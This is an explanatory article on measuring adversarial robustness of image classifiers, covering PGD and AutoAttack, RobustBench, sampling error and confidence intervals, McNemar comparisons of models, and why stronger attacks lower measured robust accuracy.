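# Measuring adversarial robustness on very large test sets, and the effect of stronger attacks on each input

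## What does a robust accuracy figure measure?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Its accuracy is the share of test pictures it classifies correctly. Adversarial robustness also requires the classifier to stay correct when someone deliberately alters a picture so slightly that a person would still see the same thing in it. Researchers measure this by running an attack, an automated search for an alteration that causes an error, on every picture in a test set. The classifier's robust accuracy is the share of pictures that it classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no such alteration.

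A robust accuracy figure depends on the model, the images in the test set and the strength of the attack. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the last two with a test set of one million web images and a new attack. How much such improvements can help depends on what the figure measures and how it can be wrong.

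### Adversarial examples and the threat model

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong class. They succeeded on every picture they tried, and the altered versions were hard to tell from the originals. In a typical example from *lecture 11*, a set of MIT course notes, a classifier labels a photograph of a pig as an airliner after the addition of noise too faint to see.

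Random noise lowers accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The digits became barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to 0%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this to many small effects adding up. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of n input values, and the weights have average absolute value m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the score by ε·m·n. An image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With m = 0.01 and a shift of 8/255 per value, the score rises by about 0.96.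 If the weights are similar in size, shifts of 8/255 with random signs mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.02. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

A robustness figure means little until the evaluator has fixed a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. Evaluators usually assume a white-box attacker, who can read the model's weights and compute its gradients (how fast the output changes with each input value). Real attackers often know less, but evaluators make this assumption to test the model in the worst case.

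The perturbation budget, ε, usually limits how much an attack can change any single pixel value. Digital images store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the usual ε of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 lets every value change by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. The usual ε for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, is 4/255.

The perturbation budget ε has to be small enough that the correct answer stays the same. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the attack used in that report must have been weak.

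A small budget also excludes many possible attacks. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) call resistance to such small changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that attacks in the wild differ considerably from them. A model with 70% robust accuracy at 8/255 could have any accuracy against an attacker who sticks a printed patch on the object in front of the camera.

### Why nobody can compute the exact value

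Write x₁ to xₙ for the test images, y₁ to yₙ for their correct classes and f(x) for the class that the model assigns to x. The definition that Croce and colleagues give then amounts to this:

robust accuracy = the share of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of δ, that is, the largest change to any one value. The permitted changes include making no change, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

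The "for every" condition is hard to check. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 whole-number settings, which makes roughly 10 to the power of 3,780 candidate pictures around a single test image, far too many to try. A general shortcut is also unlikely, because the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the network grows. Exact methods exist, but they do not scale to networks of useful size.

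Evaluators therefore settle for bounds, and an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the attack finds an altered image within the budget that the model gets wrong, the model is not robust on the original image, and anyone can verify this by running the model on the altered one. If the attack finds nothing, the evaluator counts the image as robust, even though a better search might have succeeded. The measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high for the images tested, but never too low.

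Certified methods try to prove that no permitted change to a given image alters the model's answer. The share of images that are correctly classified and have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. One common kind of method computes a region that contains every output the network could produce from the permitted inputs. If the correct class wins everywhere in that region, the image is certified. But the region has to be larger than the real set of outputs, because computing the real set is intractable. If the extra part includes outputs where a wrong class wins, the method can't certify the image, even if no permitted change would alter the model's answer.

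Suppose an attack breaks 35 of 100 images, counting those the model misclassified without any attack, and a certifier proves 40 others safe. The true robust accuracy is then between 40% and 65%, because neither method settles the remaining 25 images. Croce and colleagues report that certified lower bounds often underestimate robustness significantly, especially for models trained without the certification method, while the upper bounds from attacks are typically much tighter. Published figures for large models therefore nearly always come from attacks, so the quality of the attack matters a great deal.

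### One image under attack

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made popular. It starts from the model's raw scores. For each class i the last layer of the network produces a number zᵢ, the logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

The attacker tries to lower p_y, the probability the model gives to the correct class y. PGD usually does this by changing the image to raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, which is near zero when p_y is close to 1 and grows as p_y falls. Most classifiers are trained by adjusting their weights to minimise the same loss.

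Each round then applies one update:

new x = Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ loss) )

The gradient ∇ₓ loss has one entry per pixel value, and the attacker gets all of them from one forward and one backward pass through the network. The attack uses only the signs of these entries. Each pixel value has its own allowance under the budget, so a small shift does the most damage when every value moves by the full step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π returns any value that has moved more than ε from the original picture to the edge of the permitted range, and keeps every value between 0 and 255. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier introduced the "fast gradient sign method", which takes a single step of size ε. PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. It also usually starts at a random point within the budget, because a search that always starts at the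 original picture can keep getting stuck in the same place.

This example attacks a photograph of a cat, with ε = 8 and α = 2 in pixel units. The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as in the real attack. The table leaves out seven of the ten classes because their scores are so low. Its second column tracks the red value of one pixel, which starts at 120 and can range from 112 to 128.

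| Stage | Red value | Cat logit | Dog logit | Frog logit | P(cat) | Loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 120 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.23 | −1.5 |
| Random start | 123 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.25 | −1.4 |
| Step 1 | 125 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.38 | −0.9 |
| Step 2 | 127 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.4 |
| Step 3 | 128 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.78 | +0.1 |

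The model initially predicts "cat" fairly confidently, and the random start hardly changes this, as expected of random noise. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient as a weighted sum over the logits, where the correct class has weight p_y − 1 and every other class is weighted by its own probability. At the random start the weights are −0.22 for cat, +0.19 for dog and +0.03 for frog, so the attack pushes the cat score down and the dog score up, and mostly ignores the frog. In step 3 the red value would have reached 129, but the projection brings it back to 128.

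The last column shows the margin, which is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the correct class. Once the margin is positive, the model classifies the image as "dog" and the evaluator no longer counts the image as robust. If the attack had run out of steps while the margin was still −0.4, the image would have counted as robust, even though one more step was enough to make the model misclassify it.

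This happens with real models. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked pictures (adversarial training) and then tested it at ε = 8 with steps of size 2. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered pictures, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. The network and the budget were the same for all three attacks, which differed only in the effort put into the search.

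Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think that twenty steps of PGD would miss few adversarial examples. They restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several pictures and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also allowed that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. This weakens their argument, because 100,000 runs of one method can reach similar losses and all miss the same points. Croce and Hein later identified the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two causes of failure shared by every such run.

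### RobustBench

When each research group picks its own attack, a high robust accuracy may reflect either a strong model or a weak attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard and model library, is meant to prevent model builders from making that choice. Croce and colleagues fixed the threat models in advance, capping the change to each pixel value at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 for ImageNet. RobustBench has separate rankings for other kinds of change, such as blur and digital noise. At the time of their paper, the leaderboards held more than 120 evaluations.

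The leaderboard's maintainers run AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, on every model entered. Each attack is tried only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. The maintainers also invite attacks from outside, and if one of these gives a lower robust accuracy, the leaderboard lists it as the best known value next to AutoAttack's figure. For the top CIFAR-10 model at the time, the best known value was 66.56% and AutoAttack's figure was 66.58%. On ImageNet, the evaluation uses a fixed random sample of 5,000 images because Croce and colleagues judged it infeasible to run computationally demanding attacks on all 50,000 validation images.

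RobustBench excludes three kinds of classifier. The first has gradients with respect to the input that are generally zero, for example because it rounds the input coarsely before processing it. A gradient attack gets no direction from such a model, though there may be many adversarial examples close to the input. The second has a random component and can give different answers to the same picture, which changes even the definition of robust accuracy. The third solves an optimisation problem each time it classifies, and computing gradients through that loop is very hard or takes a great deal of computation. Defences of these kinds often stop the standard attacks without making the model much safer. RobustBench accepts certified models, according to its package page.

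Croce and colleagues concede that the exclusions could steer research away from some ideas, but say they preferred a reliable ranking to an open one. That seems a fair choice for a leaderboard. However, RobustBench figures apply to a class of models on which the standard attacks are known to work reasonably well, and it would be a mistake to trust such a figure as much for a model outside that class.

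### Three sources of error

Even a carefully produced figure can differ from the one a user cares about, which is the share of inputs in actual use on which the model is correct and cannot be broken within the budget. The difference splits into three parts:

reported figure − figure of interest = attack gap + sampling error + distribution mismatch

The attack gap is the measured robust accuracy minus the true robust accuracy on the same test images. It comes from adversarial examples that the attack missed, so it is zero or positive. Adding images doesn't reduce it. If an attack misses the adversarial examples for 5 in every 100 images, about 50,000 images in a million will wrongly count as robust, so the larger test gives a more precise estimate of the same inflated percentage.

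We can't know the exact gap between a measured robust accuracy and the true value, but a stronger attack can show the minimum gap for a weaker one. Xie and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model labelled "Mixing" and measured a robust accuracy of 74.96% under PGD with cross-entropy, 68.06% under AutoAttack and 67.07% under 17 attacks combined. The PGD figure is therefore at least 7.89 percentage points too high. The gap also differs between models, which can change their ranking. Of the ten CIFAR-10 models they compared, Mixing ranked first under PGD with cross-entropy and third under AutoAttack.

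Sampling error is the difference between the true robust accuracy on the test images and that on the whole population they came from. It can have either sign, because a sample may contain too many easy images or too few, and it shrinks as the number of images grows. The small variation between repeated runs of the same attack is a separate quantity. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on one CIFAR-10 model with four random seeds, the result was 62.82% with a standard deviation of 0.016 points. This shows that the procedure is repeatable on those images, but other images might give a different figure, and an attack can miss the same adversarial examples every time.

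Even with a perfect attack and unlimited test images, robust accuracy can mislead if the test images differ from those the model will be used on. Photographs uploaded by the public, for example, may be quite unlike the ones in ImageNet. The effect of this distribution mismatch seems to depend on how different the images are. Croce and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models on several variants of that dataset, including newly collected pictures and pictures from another source, and found that models with higher robust accuracy on the original also tended to have higher robust accuracy on the variants.

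Xie and colleagues report a much less reassuring result. They used their own attack on the five top ImageNet models from RobustBench and measured relative robustness, the share of images whose predicted class the attack could not change, whether or not the prediction was right. Relative robustness was above 59% on the ImageNet test images and below 19% on CC1M, their set of a million web images. The models' ranking also changed. The CC1M images have no ImageNet labels and show all sorts of objects and scenes, so they differ from the ImageNet test set in kind as well as in number, and the drop alone doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

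## How far off can a small test set be?

Sampling error is the only one of these errors that an evaluator can estimate from the test result alone. The estimate needs the size of the test set and the measured robust accuracy, which is the share of images the model still classified correctly under attack.

### The margin of error

Suppose that an evaluator draws n images at random from a very large population, and that a share p of the population would survive the attack. Give each image a score of 1 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't, so that the population average is p. A score of 1 lies 1 − p above the average and occurs with probability p. A score of 0 lies p below the average and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore

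p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of n scores has variance n·p(1 − p). Dividing the sum by n gives the measured robust accuracy, and it divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured figure and the population figure:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For large n, about 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of p. The table lists this margin for p = 0.7, which is close to the robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 models in Xie and colleagues' comparison.

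| Images | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) | Margin as a number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.05 | ±4.02 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | ±2.84 | 28 |
| 5,000 | 0.65 | ±1.27 | 64 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 | ±0.90 | 90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | ±0.09 | 898 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. A margin of one point takes about 8,100 images and a margin of a tenth of a point takes about 807,000, so a million images is roughly the right number for measuring robust accuracy to one decimal place. That precision is useful only if the attack's error is equally small. If an attack overstates robust accuracy by one point, its error equals the standard error at 2,100 images and exceeds it on any larger set. For the Mixing model, whose PGD figure was at least 7.89 points too high, the two errors are equal at about 36 images.

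The formula assumes independent draws. Ten photographs of the same dog provide less information than ten unrelated photographs, so a test set with many near-duplicates has a wider margin of error than the formula gives for its size.

It also breaks down when almost all images survive or almost none do. If one image in 500 survives, the measured share is 0.2% with a margin of 0.39 points, and the interval runs from −0.19% to 0.59%. A negative share is impossible. The trouble is that the evaluator doesn't know p and has to put the measured share into the formula instead, and a measured share near zero makes the standard error look too small. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this. It contains every value of p for which the measured share lies within 1.96 of that value's own standard errors. With p̂ for the measured share and z for 1.96, its two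 ends are

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For one survivor in 500, the Wilson interval runs from 0.04% to 1.12%. For 350 survivors in 500, the Wilson and simple intervals differ by less than 0.2 percentage points at either end, so the simple one is good enough. A common rule of thumb is to use the Wilson interval when fewer than about ten images survived or fewer than about ten failed. For example, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 0.28% for one CIFAR-10 defence, which is 28 survivors among 10,000 images but would be about three among 1,000.

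### How many images evaluators use

In their 2020 AutoAttack study, Croce and Hein attacked the whole test set for most datasets but only 1,000 validation images for ImageNet. They measured 27.6% robust accuracy for an ImageNet model whose developers had reported 33.38%. The 95% interval around their figure, 24.8% to 30.4%, excludes the developers' figure, so a thousand images were enough to detect an overestimate of this size, though not to rank two models one point apart.

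The RobustBench subset of 5,000 ImageNet images has a margin of error of about 1.4 points for a model with robust accuracy near 57%. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so the subset contains about five images per class, and a random draw of this size would miss about five classes on average. The subset can therefore give a reasonable estimate of overall robust accuracy, but not a useful one for any single class. Per-class estimates matter because robustness can vary a lot between classes. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues found large differences, with deer especially vulnerable.

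Diffusion purification is a slow defence that cleans each image with a generative model. Tests of it have used 512 images, which gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

Published figures sometimes indicate that the attack ran on a different set from the ordinary accuracy test. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) ran AutoAttack on face-recognition networks with several very small perturbation budgets. For one undefended network they report an ordinary accuracy of 95.0% and a robust accuracy of 95.9% at ε = 0.00001, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy on the same images, so the two figures probably come from different images, or from different processing of the same ones. A random subset of about a thousand images could easily produce such a difference, since its standard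 error would be 0.7 points. The discrepancy hardly matters for their argument, which relies on much bigger contrasts, such as 89.6% for this network against 0.3% for a defended one at ε = 0.0005. But it would mislead a reader who subtracted one figure from the other to measure the attack's damage.

### Variation between runs

Repeating AutoAttack on the same images changes the measured robust accuracy very little. When Croce and colleagues repeated it with different seeds on four models, the standard deviations ranged from 0.000 to 0.018 percentage points. The largest, equivalent to about two images in 10,000, came from a CIFAR-100 model with a robust accuracy of 28.84%. For that model, the standard error from sampling 10,000 images is 0.45 points, 25 times as large. Reporting only the spread over seeds therefore makes a result look far more precise than it is.

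Library versions made more difference than the seeds did. Using different versions of two standard software libraries changed a model's clean accuracy on the 5,000 ImageNet images by up to 0.16 points, or eight images. Croce and colleagues suspected that small changes in how the libraries resize images caused this, and they now require specific versions.

Variation between runs can be much larger when the model has a random component. Croce and Hein attacked one such defence five times on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured an average robust accuracy of 26.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. The standard error from sampling is 1.4 points, so an evaluator has to account for both sources of variation in this case.

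### Comparing two models on the same images

Leaderboard readers usually want to know which of two models is better, and the margins above can be misleading for that comparison. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Xie and colleagues tested, the top two, RWRN-70-16 and WRN-70-16, score 71.10% and 70.70% under AutoAttack. Each figure has a margin of 0.89 points, more than twice the 0.40-point gap between them. If the models had been tested on separate sets of 10,000 images, that gap would have a standard error of 0.64 points and would be little evidence that one model is better.

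But both models faced the same 10,000 test images. An image that survives under both models, or under neither, adds nothing to the gap, so only the disagreements matter. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, makes use of this. Let b be the number of images that survive only under the first model, and c the number that survive only under the second. If the models are equally robust, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin, and b − c has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √(b + c). The test therefore computes

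z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

By chance alone, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. Here b − c is 40, but the published percentages don't determine b + c, so the table shows the result for several possible values. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models are equally robust.

| Disagreements (b + c) | Only first survives (b) | Only second survives (c) | z | p-value |
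|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 4.0 | 0.00006 |
| 400 | 220 | 180 | 2.0 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 520 | 480 | 1.3 | 0.21 |
| 2,000 | 1,020 | 980 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 4,126 | 2,083 | 2,043 | 0.6 | 0.53 |

The first model is significantly better, at the usual 5% level, if the two disagree on at most 416 images, about 4% of the test set. The percentages are consistent with any even number of disagreements from 40 to 5,820. If the models' failures were unrelated, they would disagree on about 4,126 images, and testing both on the same images would bring no advantage. Real models probably disagree less than that. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one robust model often fool other robust models too, which suggests that many images are hard for all of them. It is still unknown whether the true number is below 416. Evaluators could settle such cases with almost no extra work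 by publishing a list of the images each model still classified correctly under attack.

A stronger attack can also change the gap. PMA+, the combination of two attacks that Xie and colleagues recommend, lowers the two figures to 71.05% and 70.61%. This widens the gap from 40 images to 44 and raises the limit on disagreements from 416 to about 500.

Many leaderboard gaps are small. When the ten CIFAR-10 models are sorted by their AutoAttack figures, six of the nine gaps between neighbours are below half a point. The smallest gap, 0.11 points, is 11 images out of 10,000. It would be significant only if the two models disagreed on no more than 31 images, which seems very unlikely for networks trained separately. The largest gap, 2.64 points, is significant however much the two models' failures overlap, because even the greatest possible number of disagreements, 6,124, gives z = 3.4.

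McNemar's test can't correct for a weak attack. Under PGD with cross-entropy, the Mixing model ranked first, 98 images ahead of RWRN-70-16. That lead is statistically significant if the two models' results differed on fewer than 2,500 images. Under AutoAttack, Mixing was 304 images behind RWRN-70-16. An evaluator who used only PGD could therefore have found a statistically significant lead for the wrong model.

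### How choosing the best result creates optimism

A small random test set gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of robustness. The result from any one set may be too high or too low, but the average over many such sets would be correct.

Testing several models on the same set and reporting only the best result biases that result upward. Suppose ten models all have a true robust accuracy of 70%. Their measured accuracies scatter around 70%, and the highest is due to luck. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the models' errors were unrelated, the best result would therefore be too high by an average of 2.2 percentage points on 1,000 images, 0.7 on 10,000 and 0.07 on a million.

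In practice the ten models share the same images, so an easy set raises all ten figures together without favouring any of them. If ρ is the correlation between two models' results on the same images, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, any two of the models disagree on 8.4% of the images, and the winner's figure is on average 1.0 point too high on 1,000 images and 0.3 points too high on 10,000. The excess is also smaller when the models differ in true robustness, because the winner then depends less on luck. An evaluator can avoid the bias by choosing the model on one set of images and measuring it on another.

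Picking the model with the highest measured robustness tends to select the one on which the attack works worst, and a bigger or fresh test set doesn't correct this. Suppose that ten models are equally robust, but the attack misses adversarial examples for 1% of the images on nine of them and 6% on the tenth. The tenth model will score highest on nearly any large test set, by about five percentage points.

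An evaluator can safely try many attacks on one model and keep the lowest accuracy, because every image an attack breaks is a real failure of the model. However, this can exaggerate the winning attack's lead over its rivals. Xie and colleagues tried five values for the number of steps in the opening stage of their Probability Margin Attack and kept the best. On RWRN-70-16, the chosen value gave 71.10%, four images in 10,000 better than the strongest earlier single attack, at 71.14%. The other four values gave between 71.13% and 71.16%, so with any of them the lead would have been at most one image.

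### When the subset is easier than the full set

Some subsets are easier because of how they are chosen. An evaluator who attacks only the images that the model already classifies correctly leaves out the hardest ones. For Swin-L, one of the ImageNet models in their study, Xie and colleagues report an ordinary accuracy of 78.18% and a robust accuracy of 57.26% under AutoAttack, so 73.2% of the correctly classified images survived. Either the 57% or the 73% is reasonable to publish, but comparing one kind of figure with the other would suggest a 16-point improvement that doesn't exist. Croce and Hein warn that some of the robust accuracies in the papers they checked came from only part of the test set, so comparisons between papers need care even when the dataset has the same name.

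A random subset can also be easier than the full test set by chance. RobustBench's fixed ImageNet subset helps with ranking because every model is tested on the same images, which is also why McNemar's test works. But if those images happen to be easy, the measured robust accuracy will be too high for most models, and testing more models won't reveal the error.

Comparing a model's accuracy on the subset with its accuracy on the full validation set of 50,000 images would show how far off the subset is. Since the subset is a tenth of the full set, the standard error of the difference is √0.9 times the value the usual formula gives. For a model like Swin-L, the two figures should agree to within 1.3 points in 95% of random draws. If eleven models all scored higher on the subset, that would be much weaker evidence than eleven independent results, because all eleven scores would depend on the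 same draw of images.

Xie and colleagues tested eleven models from the ImageNet leaderboard, but the size of their test set is uncertain, so comparing their figures with the leaderboard's isn't a clean test of how a small subset affects results. They evidently didn't use the 5,000-image RobustBench subset. Each image in that subset is worth 0.02 percentage points, so every percentage written to two decimals must end in an even digit. Their AutoAttack results include 58.31% and 49.65%, which 5,000 images can't produce. Either 10,000 images or the full 50,000 could produce them.

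The same check raises a doubt about one of Xie and colleagues' results on CC1M. They judged that AutoAttack would need several months to run on all million images, so they report comparing it with eight other attacks on a random sample of 10,000. Of the 45 percentages in that comparison, 44 end in an even digit. With 10,000 images, about half should end in an odd digit. The sample may actually have been 5,000 images, since each image would then count for 0.02 percentage points. For relative robustness near 16.5%, this would widen the margin of error from 0.7 to 1.0 points.

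Ordinary accuracy can help show whether a high figure comes from easy images or a weak attack, because measuring it involves no attack. If a model's ordinary accuracy is also higher on the subset, easy images are at least part of the explanation. Evaluators can also use ordinary accuracy to make the subset's estimate more precise. They run the model without an attack on all 50,000 images, which takes little compute, and attack only the 5,000. They then multiply the ordinary accuracy on the full set by the share of the subset's correctly classified images that survived the attack. For a model like Swin-L, this cuts the margin of error relative to the full set from 1.3 points to 1.0. Getting the same reduction by enlarging the subset would mean attacking about 2,500 more images.

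### Rare failures

When failures are rare, a small test set usually makes a model look more robust than it is. If a model fails on one image in a thousand, a test on 500 images has a 61% chance of finding no failures. The average over many such tests is correct, because the 39% of tests that find a failure overstate the failure rate, but most evaluators would report a perfect score.

If q is the true failure rate, the probability of seeing no failure in n images is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the q for which this probability is 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small q the logarithm of 1 − q is about −q, so the answer is

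q ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A perfect score on 500 images is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. On 10,000 images the limit is 0.03%, and on a million it is three failures per million. The same limits apply to other test inputs, such as prompts for a language model. They also apply when an attack succeeds on every input. AutoAttack broke all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for one defence that Croce and Hein examined, so up to 0.03% of similar images might still survive.

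The best CIFAR-10 model that Xie and colleagues tested still fails on about 29% of images, and a few thousand images are enough to measure such a rate to within one or two percentage points. Beyond that, a stronger attack is likely to improve the estimate more than extra images would. A million images would be well worth attacking if a model failed on only a few in every hundred thousand, but today's robust image classifiers fail far more often.

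## Why do stronger attacks lower the measured robustness?

A stronger attack lowers the measured robust accuracy because it makes the model misclassify images on which a weaker attack failed. The size of the drop depends on why the weaker attack failed on those images.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, trace these misses to two compromises. First, the attack maximises a smooth loss because an answer is either right or wrong, which gives no useful gradient to follow, and the change with the highest loss may not produce a wrong answer. Second, the search may not find that change. Standard PGD, which takes fixed-size steps to raise the cross-entropy loss, can fail in both ways. Xia and colleagues also count a third error, from using a pixel budget to stand for "looks the same to a person", but no attack can remove it because it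 comes from the threat model.

### Step size and Auto-PGD

The best step size for PGD depends on the model. Large steps cross the permitted range quickly but can jump over a narrow peak in the loss, while small steps climb more reliably but may never get far from where they started. Croce and Hein ran PGD with several fixed step sizes on 43 models, using 100 steps and five restarts. On one CIFAR-10 defence, steps of ε/10 left a robust accuracy of 17.04% and steps of 2ε left 4.39%. On another, the small steps made the stronger attack, leaving 1.89% against 9.67% for the large ones. Running PGD for longer doesn't make up for a bad step size, because the loss soon levels off.

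Their remedy, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size during the attack. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, these checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss; or
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the attack has not found a higher loss since then.

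Each time the attack halves its step size, it returns to the altered image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. At ε = 8, the step size starts at 16 and drops to 8 if fewer than 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss. If the attack halved its step size at every checkpoint, the size would fall after step 57 to 2, the fixed size that Mądry and colleagues used, and would end at about 0.06.

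As a result, the attack searches broadly at first and locally later. The checkpoints are further apart in longer runs, so an attack with 1,000 steps runs for 220 of them before it can first reduce its step size. Its loss rises more slowly at the start than in a short run, but ends higher.

Auto-PGD also adds momentum, which means that each move keeps part of the previous one. If u is the point that an ordinary PGD step from the current image xₖ would reach, the next image is

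xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75·(u − xₖ) + 0.25·(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on each model, using three step sizes with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 models. The average gain was modest, with a mean robust accuracy of 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the most reliable fixed-step version. On most of the models where Auto-PGD did worse, PGD with steps of 2ε beat PGD with any smaller step size. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences make the gradient so misleading that jumping around the permitted range, almost at random, works better than following the gradient.

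### Gradients that vanish

When the model is almost certain of the correct answer, all the class weights in the cross-entropy gradient (p_y − 1 for the correct class y, and p_i for each wrong class i) are close to zero. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so this would do no harm in exact arithmetic. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and a small enough number is rounded to zero.

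The cat photograph from the earlier example has logits of 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 0.5 for frog. If the developer multiplies all the model's logits by 100, the order of the classes stays the same for every image, so the model gives the same answers and is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of "dog" for this photograph falls from 0.18 to about 10⁻⁶⁵. Single-precision arithmetic, which most neural networks use, cannot represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero. The whole gradient is then zero, and PGD does not change the image.

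Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They attacked 1,000 test images with 100 steps of PGD, first on the original model and then after dividing its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original model, nearly all the gradient entries were zero and PGD had very little effect. Dividing the logits made the same attack work much better.

The overestimate was large. The model's ordinary accuracy was 81.30%. On the full test set, Auto-PGD and all six fixed-step versions of PGD, using the cross-entropy loss, reduced it to exactly 78.94%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. An evaluator who saw the first seven attacks agree to two decimal places might well have concluded that a stronger attack would not lower the accuracy further.

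### Losses that don't depend on confidence

Dividing the logits works only if the evaluator suspects the problem and picks a suitable constant. Croce and Hein instead designed a loss that gives the same value whatever the scale of the logits, the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −( z_y − max z_i ) / ( z_π1 − z_π3 )

The maximum runs over the wrong classes, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. For the cat photograph, the loss is −(4.0 − 2.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or −0.43. The loss stays the same if we add 10 to every logit, because neither difference changes, or if we multiply every logit by 100, because the fraction becomes 150/350, which is still 0.43. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model is right and positive when it is wrong.

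The denominator also makes the attack tend to raise the logit of a single incorrect class, because lowering the third-highest logit moves the loss closer to zero when the top two are held fixed. The answer changes once one incorrect logit exceeds the correct one.

The numerator alone, with its minus sign, is the margin, which many attacks use as their loss. The margin changes with the scale of the logits, but its gradient always gives the strongest wrong class a weight of +1 and the correct class a weight of −1, however confident the model is, so only extreme rescaling would cause trouble. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) gives a theoretical argument for using the margin. A model is robust on an image exactly when the margin stays negative for every permitted change, so it is enough to check the altered image with the largest margin.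 If a search could always find that image, no other loss would be necessary.

Real searches are imperfect, and using the margin as the loss gives mixed results. When Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the margin in their most reliable fixed-step version of PGD, the average robust accuracy fell from 54.84% to 50.42%. Three of the 43 models account for about three quarters of that fall, and on several others the margin did slightly worse than cross-entropy. On the model from Atzmon and colleagues, PGD with the margin reached 40.21%, while the plain DLR loss got no lower than about 44%, even though DLR was designed for such cases. Across all the models, however, the margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, so DLR was the safer choice.

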